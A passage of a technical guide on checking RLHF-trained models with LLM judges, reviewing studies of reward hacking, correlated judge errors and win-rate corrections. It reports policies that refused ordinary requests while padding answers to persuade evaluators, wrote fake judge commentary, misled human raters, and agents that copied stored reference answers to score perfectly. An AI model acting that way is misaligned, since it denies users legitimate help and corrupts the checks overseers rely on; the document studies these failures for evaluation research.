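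The pressure adds up if the developer keeps using the same judge. Ten rounds of choosing among 20 candidates, each starting from the last winner, can apply up to 30 nats of pressure. A developer who has tuned several generations of a model with one judge should therefore confirm the result with a judge that wasn't used in any of those rounds.

The limit of $20p$ is useful only when $p$ is small. If the reward model also overrates answers that end with a quotation, reinforcement learning may have added one to nearly every response long before the judge evaluates a checkpoint. In that case $p$ is close to 1, so the limit rules out nothing.

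### A held-out judge that missed the failure

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report runs in which a judge missed severe reward hacking even though its verdicts never served as the reward. Like Gao and colleagues, they used one model's scores as the measure of true quality. This "gold" judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these scores, then used the fine-tuned models as training judges in place of a reward model.

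The researchers trained two main kinds of judge. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation), then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching the gold scores. The researchers trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored each checkpoint's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

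The check worked with the non-reasoning judges. The policies' rewards climbed towards the maximum of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. A larger training judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the Llama policy.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer comparing the reward with the gold score would have seen both go up and continued training. But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs of a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text meant to convince an evaluator that refusing was correct. The gold judge's instructions already called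 for very poor scores for responses written to manipulate the score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

The same policy also fooled a judge that had not been used in the experiment. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6% on these prompts, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%. These figures include the benchmark's correction for style, which raised the policy's score from 85.6%. On the benchmark's difficult user requests, which have a stronger baseline, the policy scored 39.1%.

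The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the evidence that these exploits work on GPT-4.1 comes from one starting model. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests by similar means.

How well a training judge agreed with the gold judge did not predict which outcome would follow. In this table, 100 means perfect agreement on a fixed set of responses:

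| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

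The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only training against the distilled one produced exploits that fooled the gold judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning made the difference. A plausible explanation is that the distilled judge picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that found those weaknesses in the distilled judge could also use them against the gold judge. That can't explain the result with GPT-4.1, because the training judge wasn't distilled from it. There the policy probably exploited the trouble many language models have separating the text they are evaluating from instructions about how to evaluate it.

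A person would have noticed the problem by reading ten of these outputs or by tracking how often the policy refused harmless requests. A shared bias toward confident or flattering answers would be much harder to spot.

### Whether exploits carry over between judges

Mathematics problems allow a more direct measurement, because a program can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer GSM8K problems without reasoning first. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%.

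Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to other judges, none of which had influenced the training. The last column divides the rise in each false-positive rate by the largest rise possible:

| Judge | False-positive rate before | After | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (supplied the training signal) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 60% |
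| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 17% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% | 20% |

Using a judge from another model family did not reliably keep it from being fooled. The Gemma judge was fooled more than the larger Qwen judges, although it was also the least strict at the start. Requiring judges from three families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. The wrong answers that got past the judge after training used no obvious trick. They were well structured and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

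Zhou chose a setting in which exploits are easy to find. A judge's false acceptances can only come from wrong answers, so the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can't exceed the policy's error rate, which was about 80% here. When the policies reasoned before answering and got 76% to 88% of problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

Wang found less transfer than Zhou. Wang trained policies against Qwen2.5 judges, then showed the wrong answers that had fooled those judges to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. By the measure in the last column above, answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 5% for one policy and −18% for the other. A negative figure means that Llama accepted these answers less often than wrong answers from before training. Answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges scored between 7% and 36%.

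Exploits that fooled the weakest judge hardly carried over to other judges, while those that fooled the better judges partly did. If this holds more generally, improving a reward model makes the held-out check less sensitive, because the remaining exploits are more likely to fool other good judges too. However, the evidence is thin, and the highest figures are somewhat inflated because the answer-checking program marked some correct answers as wrong.

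### Judge accuracy and the capability gap

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model's verdicts are the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit the model that judges it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If they are right, a judge that was adequate for one generation of a model will become inadequate as the policy overtakes it. Developers can keep using the same judge if only its own accuracy matters.

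Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 67% and soon passed it. The judge evaluated each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favorable verdicts. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy had learned to write fake judge commentary, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer could watch for shrinking evaluations without collecting extra data.

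The proposed remedy is debate, in which the same model also plays a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides, and earns whatever reward the solution loses. Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy no longer fell after its peak. Rewards based on the known answers gave a peak of 77.3%. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favored length.

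To test the effect of the judge's strength, the researchers stopped it from reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it faster. This doesn't settle whether the gap between the judge and the policy was the cause, because weakening the judge lowers its accuracy as well as widening that gap.

Wang tried to separate the two by combining different policies and judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 judge-policy pairs in 42 training runs on GSM8K. Each judge was given a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right served as the reward.

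Wang measured a judge's accuracy before training by its AUC, the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The depth of hacking is the rise in the false-positive rate late in training as a share of the largest rise possible. These are six of the pairs, all with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which got 33% of held-out problems right before training:

| Judge | Judge's AUC | Accepted by the judge, before and after | Policy's accuracy after | Depth of hacking |
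|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, but no pair's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points at any stage. Most of the answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a mistake. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

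Accuracy may have stayed flat partly because the policies had little to gain from such short training. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear improvement. The smaller policy's lack of progress therefore can't be blamed on the judges, although the weaker judges probably did cause its losses.

Hacking went less deep under more accurate judges, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairs and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. To measure the capability gap, Wang used

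$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

with the policy's accuracy before training in the second term. A larger gap means a larger lead for the judge. The gap was 2.40 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one. If the gap set the pace, the first judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, it took about 26 steps to reach a depth of 0.5, and the second took about 90.

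But 12 pairs are too few to show that accuracy matters more than the gap. The gap's correlation with the depth of hacking was −0.30, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy, so Wang did not really test the situation Kenton and colleagues describe. All the models were small, and the judges answered without reasoning. According to the paper, an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

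The two studies agree that a policy exploits a less accurate judge sooner or more deeply. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely moved the peak, which is some evidence against a separate effect of the gap between policy and judge, but they tested only two policy sizes. Wang's study and the one by Kenton and colleagues both used the judge as the reward, so their results show how well a judge holds up when a policy is trained against it. They don't show how often a judge that isn't used as the reward shares the reward model's errors.

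### Mistakes that models have in common

Researchers first tried to cancel out reward models' errors by combining several models. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Averaging removes errors that differ between models but not errors they share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, counting only the questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly. Each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with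 13% for random picks.

The overlap was larger between more accurate models. In the researchers' regression on the first collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so 74% of the time. Coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second, where a shared architecture adds 8. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

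A stronger judge is still the better choice. Suppose each judge solves the problems itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If a weaker judge fails on 50% of the problems that the policy gets wrong, and gives the policy's answer on 52% of those failures, it accepts 26% of the policy's wrong answers. A stronger judge that fails on 20% of the same problems, and gives the policy's answer on 74% of those failures, accepts 15%. The stronger judge's error rate is 60% lower, but its false-positive rate is only 43% lower, because a larger share of its errors match the policy's.

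Kim and colleagues also had the most accurate model from each company judge other models' answers by comparing them with its own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. In an RLHF run, a policy that becomes more accurate than such a judge could therefore keep improving while its win rate stalls or falls, and the developer would mistake the improvement for reward hacking.

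According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025 with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. They found that judges favor models similar to themselves, and that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike.

Neither study of models' own answers shows whether models also make the same errors when they judge answers they didn't write. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, the earlier formula for repeated ratings makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the researchers' estimate, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five. In up to 28% of the comparisons they examined, one system seemed significantly better only because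 the analysis ignored the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge outperformed the whole panel because the weaker judges voted alike and outweighed it.

Changing the type of evaluator may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two commercial "decision models", another kind of automatic judge, and reports that their errors are correlated. Some of the correlation may come from the human labels, because judges that depart in the same way from a label that is wrong, or on which raters were split, appear to share an error.

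### What makes a judge independent of the reward model

For the judge to be independent, the reward model should first of all not have learned from the judge's scores, and especially not from its reasoning, as Liu and colleagues' distilled judges had. The policy's fine-tuning data matters too, because preference leakage can make a judge favor the policy before RLHF begins. The Gemma Team avoided direct copying by using human preferences, but their unnamed judge and their reward model may still have been built from related models. A judge tuned to agree with people may also share tastes that the raters passed on to the reward model, such as a preference for long answers.

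Choosing a judge from another company is easy and worth doing, but evidence from Zhou and from Kim and colleagues suggests that it gives only partial protection. Giving the judge information that the reward model lacks is more effective. Zhou had a judge write down its own answer before using the policy's, and accept only an exact match. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the instructions merely told it to recompute the solution while evaluating it. The higher rate fits Zheng and colleagues' observation that GPT-4 copied mistakes from the answers it was shown.

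A judge that commits to its own answer can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on the problems the policy got wrong, which was about 7% in Zhou's experiment. That rate was low partly because Zhou had the policy answer without reasoning, so the judge could solve most of the problems the policy missed. If the policy failed only on problems the judge also found hard, the two could make the same mistake more often.

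Most prompts that need a judge have no single right answer, but the developer can still let the judge look up factual claims, run any code in the response, or consult a reference response written by a person. This information does not make the judge safe to use as a reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that a small policy learned to exploit a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer to every problem.

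The developer can also test directly whether a judge's errors are independent of the reward model's. One way is to overtrain a policy against the reward model until people clearly prefer an earlier checkpoint, then have each candidate judge compare the two. A judge that prefers the later checkpoint shares the errors that the policy exploited, and the developer should not rely on it to check that reward model. The test covers only the exploits this policy found, so the developer should repeat it whenever the reward model changes.

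## Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

A developer can find out how far a judge's win rate is from the win rate people would give by having people compare a random sample of the same response pairs. The sample shows how often the judge errs in each direction, which lets the developer correct the win rate on the other prompts.

To correct the judge's bias, the developer needs to measure its accuracy separately on prompts where people prefer the candidate and prompts where they prefer the baseline. The judge's overall agreement with people is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the errors favor one model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 85% agreement can be biased by up to 15 points in either direction. The bias reaches 15 points if all the judge's mistakes favor the same model, and it is zero if they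 cancel out.

### The corrected win rate

Leaving ties aside, let $p$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the candidate, and $q$ the share on which the judge does. When people prefer the candidate, the judge agrees with probability $s_1$. When people prefer the baseline, it agrees with probability $s_0$. The judge's wins for the candidate are a mixture of correct and mistaken ones:

$$q = p\,s_1 + (1-p)(1-s_0)$$

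Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + s_0 - 1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge agrees with people 85% of the time when they prefer the candidate and 70% of the time when they prefer the baseline. If it gives the candidate a win rate of 56%, the human win rate is $(0.56 + 0.70 - 1)/0.55$, or about 47%, so people prefer the baseline slightly more often.

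The result crossed 50% because the two accuracies differed. If both had been 77.5%, the judge would have given the same candidate a 48.5% win rate. Equal error rates pull a win rate towards 50%, as position bias does when the order is random, but they can't make the worse model win.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena. They estimated the win rates of six older models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's accuracies and the rest to check the result. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, extending about 9 to 13 points on either side.

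### Labels from the current policy

Reward hacking changes the accuracies in the formula. As a policy learns to write responses that the judge overrates, the judge more often picks the policy when people prefer the baseline, so $s_0$ falls. If training lowers $s_0$ from 0.70 to 0.60 and people still prefer the policy 47% of the time, the judge's win rate rises from 56% to about 61%. A developer who corrects the 61% with the old accuracies will estimate that people prefer the policy 57% of the time, so the policy will appear to have gained 10 points when it hasn't improved.

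Lee and colleagues show that old labels remain usable if only the policy's quality has changed, and not the judge's two accuracies. That condition may hold for two similar candidates early in training, but a developer looking for reward hacking can't assume it does.

Even two ordinary models can differ too much to share the labels used to estimate a judge's accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, marked each answer right or wrong, so $s_1$ and $s_0$ were its accuracies on right and wrong answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of judge accuracies increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind,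 and the 95% interval for Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's was entirely below zero.

The correction failed because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Youden's J, defined as $s_1 + s_0 - 1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and treating any clear difference as a reason not to share labels. Sharing can still fail when the difference is small. In mathematics, J was similar for the two models and their true accuracies were almost equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

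In an RLHF run, the developer should therefore collect new human labels for any checkpoint that matters, such as the one chosen for release. To compare two checkpoints, the developer should have people label responses from both, preferably to the same prompts.

### How uncertain the correction is

The corrected win rate has three sources of random error, because the developer estimates $q$, $s_1$ and $s_0$ from samples. With $n$ judged prompts, $m_1$ labels that favor the candidate and $m_0$ that favor the baseline, its standard error is about

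$$\frac{1}{s_1+s_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}}$$

In the example, 1,000 judged prompts and 200 labels give a 95% interval of about ±11.8 points around the 47% estimate. The judge's own interval was ±3.1 points, but it was centered on the wrong number. Judging more prompts shrinks only the first term under the root, so even unlimited verdicts would leave the interval at about ±10.4 points. The fraction in front of the root nearly doubles every error, and it grows as the judge's accuracy approaches chance.

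Using the 200 human labels alone would give ±6.9 points, so the correction did worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If the two accuracies are equal and there are many labels, the correction can beat the labels alone only when the judge is right at least 85.4% of the time, and then only for win rates around 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

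The result assumes that labelling for the correction costs as much as labelling the candidate's own comparisons. The formula is attractive mainly because reused labels would cost nothing, but reward hacking violates the assumption that reuse depends on.

### Prediction-powered inference

When the labels do come from the current policy, prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of them. The developer measures how far the judge's win rate is from people's on the labelled prompts and subtracts that difference from its win rate on the others:

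$$\hat p = q_{\text{other}} - (q_{\text{labelled}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

If people prefer the candidate on 47% of the labelled prompts and the judge picks it on 56%, the judge overstates the candidate's win rate by 9 points. If the judge picks the candidate on 58% of the other prompts, subtracting those 9 points gives an estimate of 49%. The developer doesn't need to know $s_1$ or $s_0$, and can count ties as half a win.

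A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are a poor guide. It starts from the human win rate on the labelled prompts and adds only part of the information from the judge:

$$\hat p = p_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{other}} - q_{\text{labelled}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the human labels alone. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. In the running example it is about 0.46. With 200 labelled prompts and 1,000 others, the methods compare as follows:

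| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Corrected win rate | ±11.8 points |
| PPI | ±7.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.0 points |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI is always more precise than the corrected win rate in large samples. They also show that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as an estimate can be when the verdicts are binary and the labelled prompts are a random sample. The sample needs to be random because labelling only the prompts that look suspicious will make the judge seem less reliable than it is.

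In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. In mathematics, its estimate was off by about one point. No correction formula seems to work well when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

A judge's accuracy may also vary between kinds of response. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that includes the judge's error rates, which can differ between groups of responses. A developer with separate prompt sets can do something similar by labelling a sample from each set and correcting each set's win rate separately.

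### How many labels a judge can save

PPI++ can't replace most of the human labels unless the judge is very accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that for binary verdicts no unbiased method can make $m$ labels worth more than

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This holds however many prompts the judge evaluates. In the running example $\rho^2$ is 0.31, so 200 labels are worth at most 288. To get an interval of ±3 points, the developer would need about 740 labels with the judge's help and 1,060 without it.

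Their main theorem concerns models that are at least as good at a task as the judge is at marking it. Let $b$ be the model's true score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, and $a$ the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. If

$$0.5 \le a \le b$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best double the value of the labels. The paper's subtitle is "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

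For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. If the judge accepts every answer, its verdicts don't help identify the wrong ones, and the correlation is zero. If it catches every wrong answer but also rejects an equal number of good ones, half of its rejections are mistakes. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 180 labels alone.

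The theorem assumes that the developer chooses the labelled cases at random and that the method ignores the prompts' content. A method that labels different kinds of prompts at different rates might do somewhat better, but such methods rarely exceeded a factor of two in the researchers' tests.

A judge stronger than the candidate can exceed the limit because it does not meet the condition $a \le b$. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes $2/\epsilon$. A judge with a quarter as many mistakes could in principle make 100 labels worth 800. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best judges of 2024 exceeded a factor of two when grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B, but the factor was often well below two for models close to their own level.

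This is encouraging for the Gemma procedure, in which a large model judges a small one, but mainly for prompts that have a right answer. For a win rate, $b$ is the share of comparisons that the candidate wins, and near 50% the theorem's condition doesn't hold for any useful judge. The general limit still applies. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate in both directions, it gives:

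| Judge's agreement with people | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 110 |
| 75% | 133 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 95% | 526 |

A stronger judge helps here only if it predicts people's preferences better. The judges that agreed most with Chatbot Arena users matched only about 65% of their votes. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and expert verdicts on MT-Bench, and found limits close to two for some models and above two for none.

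The judge's value is low at 65% partly because users disagree with each other. If several people label each prompt and the developer uses the majority's choice, a good judge will match the labels more often. Each label will then be worth more but also cost more.

### Tuning a judge on a few labels

The developer can also use human labels to improve the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric until the judge agrees with them. But the judge's agreement with those labels then overstates its accuracy, just as the winning mixture's score on the prompts used to select it overstates its quality.

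In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5 and an optimizing program that revised the judge's instructions. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the reference score for 80% of them, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 included the original 15 and the judge scored those as before, it matched the reference score on 12 of the 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

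Some of the drop may have come from the labels, because senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated against their scores had labelled the rest. Even without tuning, 15 cases are too few to measure a judge, since 12 correct out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 55% to 93%.

Wahi also tested six versions of the judge's instructions on all 54 directories. Four successive changes to the rubric and the reasoning instructions produced no gain. Requiring the judge to write its explanation before its score then raised exact agreement from 23 cases (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the earlier finding that judges do better when they reason first.

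To fix this, the developer can split the labels, tune the judge on one part, and measure $s_1$ and $s_0$ on a separate part.

### Panels of judges

A panel of several judges may cost less than human labels, but adding judges reduces errors much less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used 32 judges, whose votes were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent ones. Both studies used tasks in which people decide how one sentence relates to another, so the figures may differ for comparing long responses.

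Evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different model families helps. A 2024 study by Pat Verga and colleagues found that diverse panels can outperform a single judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that in pairwise panels, judges from all four families tested favored responses from their own family, so a panel drawn from one family would favor that family's responses. However, Hossain and colleagues found that mixing families did not consistently make judges' errors more independent, and that the effect varied by dataset.

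Judges that differ only in their training run add almost nothing to a panel. Hossain and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge twice from the same base model with different random seeds. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second version increased the panel's worth by only 0.11 of a vote.

Choosing a panel's members well seems to matter more than having many. On RewardBench, the majority vote of Hossain and colleagues' panel was wrong on 319 items. Removing one group of judges with similar errors would have corrected 150 of those votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that replacing at most two members could make a panel more accurate and more independent. Either change requires human labels, because a developer can't tell from the judges' votes alone which group is wrong. A developer who uses a panel can treat its majority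 vote as one judge's verdict and correct it with PPI++.

### Auditing for flaws before training

Human labels on the current policy's outputs can reveal an exploit only after the policy has learned it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether a developer can predict the exploit before training, using policies whose only reward was a judge's verdict.

Their idea is that training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded responses with the flaw in each training step its exposure:

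$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{share of responses with the flaw} \times \text{judge's false-positive rate}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, 256 in their runs. A flaw that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, compared with 2.3 for a flaw that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, although the second fools the judge more easily.

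The researchers measured both factors for 14 kinds of flaw and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the flaw with the highest false-positive rate would have been correct in 6 of those runs, and choosing the flaw most frequent in the policy's responses would have been correct in 2. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a fixed rule and correctly predicted in three of them which flaw the policy would exploit instead.

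All of this exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts before training. On such problems, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, so the training algorithm reinforces it strongly.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the policy produced these flaws by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the researchers had to add them to the fine-tuning data. Without that addition, no exploitation occurred within the 300 steps of training. An audit also covers only the flaws on its list, and it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another flaw that the judge accepted more often later became dominant. The developer would need to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

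The same reasoning should apply to reward models trained on human preferences, though Lyu and colleagues did not test them. Before RLHF, the developer could count how often the SFT model's responses show each suspected flaw and measure how much the reward model overrates responses that have it. The developer could then test the held-out judge on the same responses to see which of the likely exploits it would miss.

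### When people are wrong

Methods that rely on human labels estimate what people prefer, so they can't correct people's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems within a limited time. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, including more of the wrong ones, but the answers were not correct more often.

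In 2026, Zhou found the same pattern with a language model as the evaluator, so the problem is not limited to hurried people. Liu and colleagues' policies that year fooled even a judge that was not used in training.

If people and the judge both accept a wrong answer, the labelled sample counts it as an agreement, so both $s_1$ and $s_0$ will look better than they are. The developer can reduce this risk by giving raters more time, reference answers and the means to run code. Since that is expensive, the developer can also treat quick labels as another cheap evaluator and correct them with a smaller set of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues note that their limits apply to crowdworkers as well as models. If the majority of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they evaluate, their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

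Software errors can also make labels wrong. In one system Wahi describes, a program converted contract reviewers' decisions into labels and marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record. This reversed some of the reviewers' decisions. An optimizer then deleted correct rules about tax clauses from the system's instructions, because the system agreed better with the faulty labels without them. Reading a few dozen labels beside the reviewers' original comments would be a quick way to check for such errors.

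### Tasks with tests or known answers

For some prompts, a program can check the response, and the developer needs neither people nor a judge to decide whether it is correct:

| Type of prompt | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a final answer | Compare with the known answer | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right number |
| Programming | Run tests | Errors in cases that the tests don't cover |
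| Instructions about length or format | Count words or parse the output | Whether the content is any good |
| Short factual questions | Compare with a reference | Correct answers in unexpected words |
| Finding a passage in a document | Measure overlap with the right passage | Correct but shortened quotations |

These checks also make mistakes, but those mistakes are easier to find. Lyu and colleagues compared their mathematics checker's verdicts with a person's on 200 responses. The two agreed on 195, and in the other five the policy had given the right answer in the wrong format. Wahi found that a rule requiring 50% overlap with the reference passage rejected correct answers that left out standard wording.

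The model must also have no access to the reference answers. In Wahi's early tests, agents found stored results from previous runs, copied the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%. One case exposed the cheating because its reference answer was nonsensical and no honest analysis could have produced it. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

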